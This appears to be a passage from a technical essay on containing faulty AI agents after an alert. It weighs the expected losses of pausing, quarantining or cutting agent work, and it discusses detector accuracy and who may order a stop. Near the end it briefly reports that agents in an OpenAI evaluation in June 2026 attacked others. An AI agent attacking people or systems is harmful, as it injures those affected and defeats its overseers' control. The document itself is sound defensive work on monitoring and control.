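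Lee and colleagues also count the response and the disruption to a legitimate user as losses from each false alarm. But their rule for deciding whether to respond assumes that the detector's report is true. Suppose the detector reports a denial-of-service attack with damage of 30 and a response cost of 10, and cutting off a legitimate user adds a loss of 30. If p is the probability that the report is right, the expected loss is 10 + 30(1 − p) from responding and 30p from ignoring the report. Responding has the lower expected loss only if p exceeds two-thirds, but under their rule the system would respond every time.

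Toth and Kruegel pointed out in 2002 that administrators couldn't keep up with alerts, and that the automatic systems meant to replace them were inflexible because they assigned each type of intrusion a set response. The framework in *Operational Characteristics of an Automated Intrusion Response System* factors in circumstances such as the account in use and the applications running, partly to limit the harm from false alarms. For AI agents, a fixed rule to pause the planner would block little legitimate work when the system is idle and a great deal in the middle of a busy day.

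Lee and colleagues warn that attempts to quantify every loss usually mislead, because some losses can't be reduced to money and probabilities. They recommend comparing relative magnitudes instead. An operator can follow that advice by finding how large a loss would have to be to change the best response, and then judging only whether the true loss is larger or smaller than that.

### The formula and the priced example

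For a single alert, the expected loss from a response is:

E = p × (v·S₁ + H·K + a·A) + (1 − p) × v·S₀

Here, p is the chance that the alert is right, and v is the value of a unit of stopped work. S₁ is the number of healthy units the response stops if the alert is right. K is one if the wrong order goes out and zero otherwise, and H is the harm that order does. A is the number of other affected units the response lets out, each doing harm a. S₀ is the number of units the response stops if the alert is false, all of which are then losses.

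In the purchasing example, let each stopped unit cost 1, the wrong order 200, and each affected unit let out 2. The alert is right half the time. With the unit counts from the earlier comparison, the losses are:

| Response | Loss if the alert is right | Loss if it is false | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the suspect agent | 218 | 0 | 109 |
| Stop everything | 61 | 80 | 70.5 |
| Block all protected actions | 48 | 40 | 44 |
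| Full quarantine | 16 | 35 | 25.5 |
| Selective cut | 18 | 10 | 14 |

For the cut, the 18 in the first column is the harm from nine affected units in the memo and the customer's answers. The 10 in the second column comes from the purchase order, which turned out to be correct.

The cut has the lower expected loss only because the alert may be false. If the alert were certain to be correct, full quarantine would lose 16 and the cut would lose 18. Their expected losses are equal when the alert has about a 93% chance of being correct.

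Rollback and repair have no row of their own because they change the losses in the existing rows. If the company can cancel the wrong order cheaply, H, the harm from that order, falls. With an alert that is right half the time, stopping only the suspect has a lower expected loss than the cut when H is below 10, the value of the work on the order itself. If the alert is right only 8% of the time, that threshold rises to about 115. To estimate H, the operator can look up what past mistakes of the same kind cost to reverse, including fees, staff time and the effects of anything customers did in the meantime.

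### How much harm wrong answers do

The loss assigned to each affected unit is the hardest value to set, because it covers everything the operator left unprotected. If that loss is a, the cut has an expected loss of 5 + 4.5a, compared with 25.5 for full quarantine. Full quarantine is therefore the better choice when a exceeds about 4.6.

A wrong price in an internal memo may well cost less than that if a colleague will check it. A wrong price may cost more if the memo goes to the board, or if the customer signs a contract based on the support agent's answer. A review of past wrong answers could settle this by recording who relied on each one and what it cost to put right. The review should treat memos and customer answers separately, since a single average could hide a few very expensive mistakes.

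### How far the taint has spread

Suppose the payroll task has also opened the memo, although it used nothing from it. The cut must now hold the salary payments, because they are protected actions by a tainted task. Its expected loss rises from 14 to 44, the same as for blocking all protected actions. The expected loss from full quarantine rises from 25.5 to 55.5. Stopping everything still has an expected loss of 70.5, so a precise response now avoids less loss than before.

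If the log is up to date, the provenance record shows how far a suspect output has spread at the moment of an alert. For planning, an operator can replay the logs of past runs. The replay treats one output at a time as faulty, traces what read it, and counts the work that would have been tainted after one second, ten seconds and so on. This shows which outputs would taint most of the system if they were wrong, without anyone having to plant a fault.

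### Whether stopped work is lost or only delayed

The calculations so far treat all stopped work as lost. If an operator pauses a task and soon lets it continue, the loss may be far smaller. Let d be the share of its value that a unit of work loses by waiting. The expected losses become 25.5d for full quarantine and 9 + 5d for the cut, so quarantine is better when d is below about 44%.

If delayed work loses a tenth of its value, quarantine loses 2.55 and stopping everything loses 7.05. The cut loses 9.5, because the wrong memo and answers still go out. Much of the case for the cut therefore depends on work that can't wait, such as a conversation with a customer. A company that can check an alert in ten minutes and release whatever it held may do better with a wide hold. Airlock's quarantine doesn't allow this, because it holds tainted files and actions permanently.

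The loss from delaying work also depends on when the delay happens. Holding payroll for an hour may do no harm in the middle of the month and a lot of harm on payday. To measure this loss, the operator can also record, for each hold, whether the work still finished by its deadline and whether anyone still wanted the result.

### The chance of an unlogged reader

Quarantine and the cut both miss an agent that read the price table through a channel the log doesn't cover. Let p be the chance that the alert is right, q the chance that such an agent exists if it is, and U the harm that agent would do. Any response that relies on the log then has an added expected loss of p·q·U. Without this term, the loss from stopping everything is 45 higher than the loss from quarantine, whether or not the alert is right. If p is 0.5, stopping everything is therefore better than quarantine when q·U exceeds 90.

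If the hidden reader would send another wrong order, causing a harm of 200, q would have to exceed 45%. If it could do harm worth 9,000, a chance of just over 1% would be enough. The threshold is higher when the operator would otherwise use the cut, which has a lower expected loss than quarantine in this example. Stopping everything is then better only if q·U exceeds 113.

Before stopping the whole system, the operator should consider blocking all protected actions. This also stops a hidden reader's order, provided the order leaves by a route the operator controls. Blocking has a lower expected loss than quarantine when q·U exceeds 37, and a lower expected loss than the cut when q·U exceeds 60. It also loses less legitimate work than a full stop. The extra work lost in a full stop is justified mainly when a hidden reader could act through an uncontrolled route or do serious harm without a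 protected action.

An operator can't measure q from the log alone, because the log may be incomplete. One test is to put a harmless, distinctive value, such as an unused product code, in an output and search for it elsewhere. If it appears in the work of an agent with no logged path to that output, a channel is missing from the log. The test gives only a minimum, because an agent can use information without repeating it. When Zhan and colleagues checked the lamps' history against Airlock's log, they could have found unlogged actions but not unlogged reads.

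A 1% chance of losing 10,000 also has the same expected loss as a certain loss of 100. A company that couldn't survive losing 10,000 would reasonably pay more than 100 to avoid that risk. For actions that could cause such a loss, it can set a limit on the acceptable chance of a leak and compare expected losses only among the responses that stay within that limit.

### Why most alerts can be false

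Most of an accurate detector's alerts can be false if faults are rare. Suppose one run in 1,000 is faulty, and the detector catches 90% of faulty runs but also raises an alert in 1% of healthy ones. In 100,000 runs, it catches 90 of the 100 faulty runs and raises 999 false alarms, so only about 8% of its alerts are correct.

If every run looked like the purchasing example, using the same response to every alert would produce these losses over 100,000 runs:

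| Response | From true alerts | From false alerts | From missed faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the suspect agent | 19,620 | 0 | 2,180 | 21,800 |
| Stop everything | 5,490 | 79,920 | 2,180 | 87,590 |
| Block all protected actions | 4,320 | 39,960 | 2,180 | 46,460 |
| Full quarantine | 1,440 | 34,965 | 2,180 | 38,585 |
| Selective cut | 1,620 | 9,990 | 2,180 | 13,790 |

Ignoring every alert would also lose 21,800, because the research agent had already finished and stopping it changed nothing. Full quarantine would therefore lose more than doing nothing, if the work it stopped were really lost. The cut still loses less than doing nothing, but its advantage depends on the false alarm rate. If that rate doubled to 2%, only about 4.3% of alerts would be correct. Stopping only the suspect loses less than the cut when fewer than about 4.8% of alerts are correct, so the operator would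 then do best to stop the suspect and let the order go ahead.

A second check can make alerts much more reliable. If it is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are independent, about 89% of the alerts that pass both checks are right. But the two checks together miss 19 of the 100 faults instead of 10, and the second takes time. Two language models that read the same text may also make the same mistake, and then the second adds little.

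### What the detector tests show

In a test by Zhan and colleagues, Airlock's detectors, which look for broken permissions and time limits, caught 35 of 36 faults. The one miss came from a failed hand-off between agents. With so few trials, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 85% to nearly 100%.

The preprint gives no false alarm rate, so the result doesn't show how often an alert would be right. These detectors should rarely be wrong about whether a task broke a rule, but a broken rule doesn't prove that the output is bad, because a healthy task that runs slowly can also exceed its time limit.

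An independent system for company networks comes closer to measuring p. Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026), in *SENTINEL-RL*, trained it to investigate suspicious logins and recommend a response. On eight days of new data, it caught 87% of the attacks, and 91% of the events it flagged were real attacks. That 91% is the chance that an alert is right only where attacks are as common as in that data. If attacks were ten times rarer and the detector otherwise performed the same, it would fall to about 50%. The system also looks for intruders with stolen credentials, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how well a detector would spot a wrong price.

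To estimate p for its own agents, a company has to record each alert and what the investigation found, separately for each type of alert. It also has to inspect some runs that raised no alert to learn how many faults the detector misses. Confirming a very low false alarm rate requires a long test. In the example with one faulty run in 1,000, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half the alerts to be correct. To support that rate with 95% confidence, a test would need roughly 3,300 healthy runs without a single false alarm.

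### Can an operator predict the work a response will destroy?

To use the formula, the operator needs an estimate of the lost work before choosing. Airlock's selective cut estimates this loss for every switch it considers, and Zhan and colleagues compared these estimates with the actual losses in 172 runs. The rank correlation was 0.13, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the estimates put the runs in exactly the right order. The 95% interval ran from −0.03 to 0.28, so the estimates may have had no predictive value. The number of actions taken predicted the lost work slightly better, with a correlation of 0.28.

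Part of the reason is that most runs had the minimum price and lost no work, which left few differences to predict. But the estimates also failed where they mattered. The cut lost 57 healthy tasks in total, and Zhan and colleagues trace 51 of them to three flaws in the pricing:

- The controller priced a revoked credential by the agent's current work, so revoking the credential of an idle agent seemed almost free even if the agent had tasks planned for later.
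- Holding a scheduled action seemed almost free if the task that had scheduled it was already finished.
- Airlock treated an agent's successive tasks within one request as connected, so it marked some healthy tasks as tainted and gave their work no value.

The purchasing example illustrates the first flaw. Late in the evening, the purchasing agent is idle but has 40 units of correct orders to place in the morning. The controller would estimate the loss from revoking its credential at 0.01.

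The researchers then recalculated the expected loss from each revocation, using the work an agent could still be expected to do within its remaining resource budget. This raised the correlation to 0.7. The 527 revocations with the lowest expected loss caused no healthy tasks to be lost, while 72 revocations with an expected loss above 1 accounted for 110 of the 115 tasks lost.

That is a large improvement, but the check used runs that were already complete. The controller has not yet used the new loss estimates to choose a response. The scripted workers also followed plans known in advance, which makes their future work much easier to estimate than that of agents that choose their next steps as they go. A rank correlation shows only whether the estimates rank losses correctly, and an operator weighing lost work against a wrong order also needs to know how large the losses are.

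Airlock's controller also departs from the formula by giving tainted work no value, which is correct only for work that the fault affected. If the alert is right half the time, the support session's 20 units contain an expected 18 units of legitimate work, because 16 are legitimate even if the alert is right and all 20 are if it is false. Multiplying the value of tainted work by the chance that it is legitimate would correct this, but the operator would first need to estimate that chance.

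New runs with language-model agents would show how accurate the revised loss estimates are. The controller would record its predicted loss before acting, and a paired run without containment would give the actual loss.

### Holding first and narrowing later

An operator rarely knows these quantities when an alert arrives, but it can choose a first step that is easy to reverse and use the time to learn more. Pausing a task or holding an order leaves every later option available, whereas Airlock can't restore a revoked permission. The operator should therefore wait to revoke permissions until someone has checked the alert, unless the agent is getting around the holds.

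The same reasoning supports starting with a wide hold. Suppose pausing the whole purchasing system loses 1.6 a minute, and the wrong order has a 10% chance of leaving while the controller is still tracing who read the table. If half of alerts are right, a full pause prevents an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.1 × 200 = 10, which justifies pausing for about six minutes. If only 8% are right, it justifies about one minute. In the main tests, Airlock's cut usually confirmed containment in well under a second, so a brief wide hold would have lost very little there. In a system whose log runs a minute or more behind, the same hold could lose more than it saves.

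There are many smaller steps between a full pause and no response. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes six alternatives to allowing or denying an action: pause it, pass it to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, change the action, defer it until a condition is met, or roll it back. The purchasing system could defer the order until its price matches the supplier's quotation. If the alert is false, the order goes out a little late and nothing else is lost. Tallam argues that a test of such a system should measure safety and usefulness together, but has so far tested only the part that makes decisions. How much work these steps would save is therefore unknown.

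### Simulating a response first

Some losses from a response are hard to foresee. For example, pausing one agent may halt several others that are waiting for its result. Vallabhaneni and colleagues describe a sandbox that tries each proposed response on a copy of the network before applying it. The sandbox is meant to catch mistakes such as isolating the only server that translates internet addresses, which would cut off every machine that depends on it. The paper reports how well the system detects attacks and how fast it works, but gives no results for the sandbox.

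A simulation should be good at finding dependencies, because the workflow's plan shows which tasks wait for which. It would be less reliable about timing, which Airlock's simulator got wrong for large systems. It would also be less reliable at predicting what a language model does when a tool stops working, since the agent might wait, give up or try another route.

Time is short during an alert, so an operator should run most simulations in advance. The operator could simulate pausing each agent and revoking each credential, then store the estimated losses until an alert involves that agent. To check the estimates, the operator could pause a few agents during a quiet period and count the work that stops.

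### Who may order a wide stop

Vallabhaneni and colleagues divide software's authority into three levels. Software may gather information freely. It may also take reversible steps, such as quarantining an inbox, once a second program has checked the reasoning. Irreversible or high-stakes steps, in which they include disconnecting a machine, need a person's approval. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they require human approval for every change to the infrastructure, which is inconsistent with the middle level. An operator needs to settle this point because it determines whether software can take reversible steps while staff are asleep.

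Human approval also takes time. In their tests, an explained recommendation reached the analyst's screen about four seconds after the alert. In the smart-home service, the next wrong lamp command was due 7.6 seconds after the late alert, so a person would have had less than four seconds to read the recommendation and decide. Software would therefore have to place the first hold.

How wide a hold the software may place should depend on how long a person takes to respond. Suppose staff need 30 minutes to answer, and waiting costs the purchasing system the same as before, 1.6 a minute for all 80 units or 0.02 for each. These are the expected costs of holding work until someone answers, beside the expected harm that the hold prevents:

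| Hold for 30 minutes | Cost, alert right 50% of the time | Harm prevented | Cost, alert right 8% of the time | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 42 | 109 | 47 | 18 |
| All tainted tasks | 15 | 109 | 20 | 18 |
| The wrong order only | 3 | 100 | 6 | 17 |

Software could justifiably stop everything and wait for a person when the more reliable alert fires, but it should hold only the order when the less reliable one does. The figures apply only if each hold is in place before the order leaves and staff decide correctly when they answer.

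A team deciding whether to pause its own agents has a reason to keep them running, because a pause loses the team's own work while a leak may harm a customer or another department. The staff who advised against stopping OpenAI's evaluation in June 2026 were not the ones its agents later attacked. Someone outside the team doesn't have this incentive, but may not know what a pause would destroy and has little reason to avoid one. One solution is to let either the team or the outsider order a short, reversible hold, and require both to agree before it becomes long or permanent.

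The automated responder needs its own off switch because, like any other software, it can be faulty. Vallabhaneni and colleagues include one that returns their system to simple logging in under a minute. A company can also test its staff with unannounced drills, including some at night, to measure how long it takes to reach someone with the authority to decide and how long that person takes to decide.
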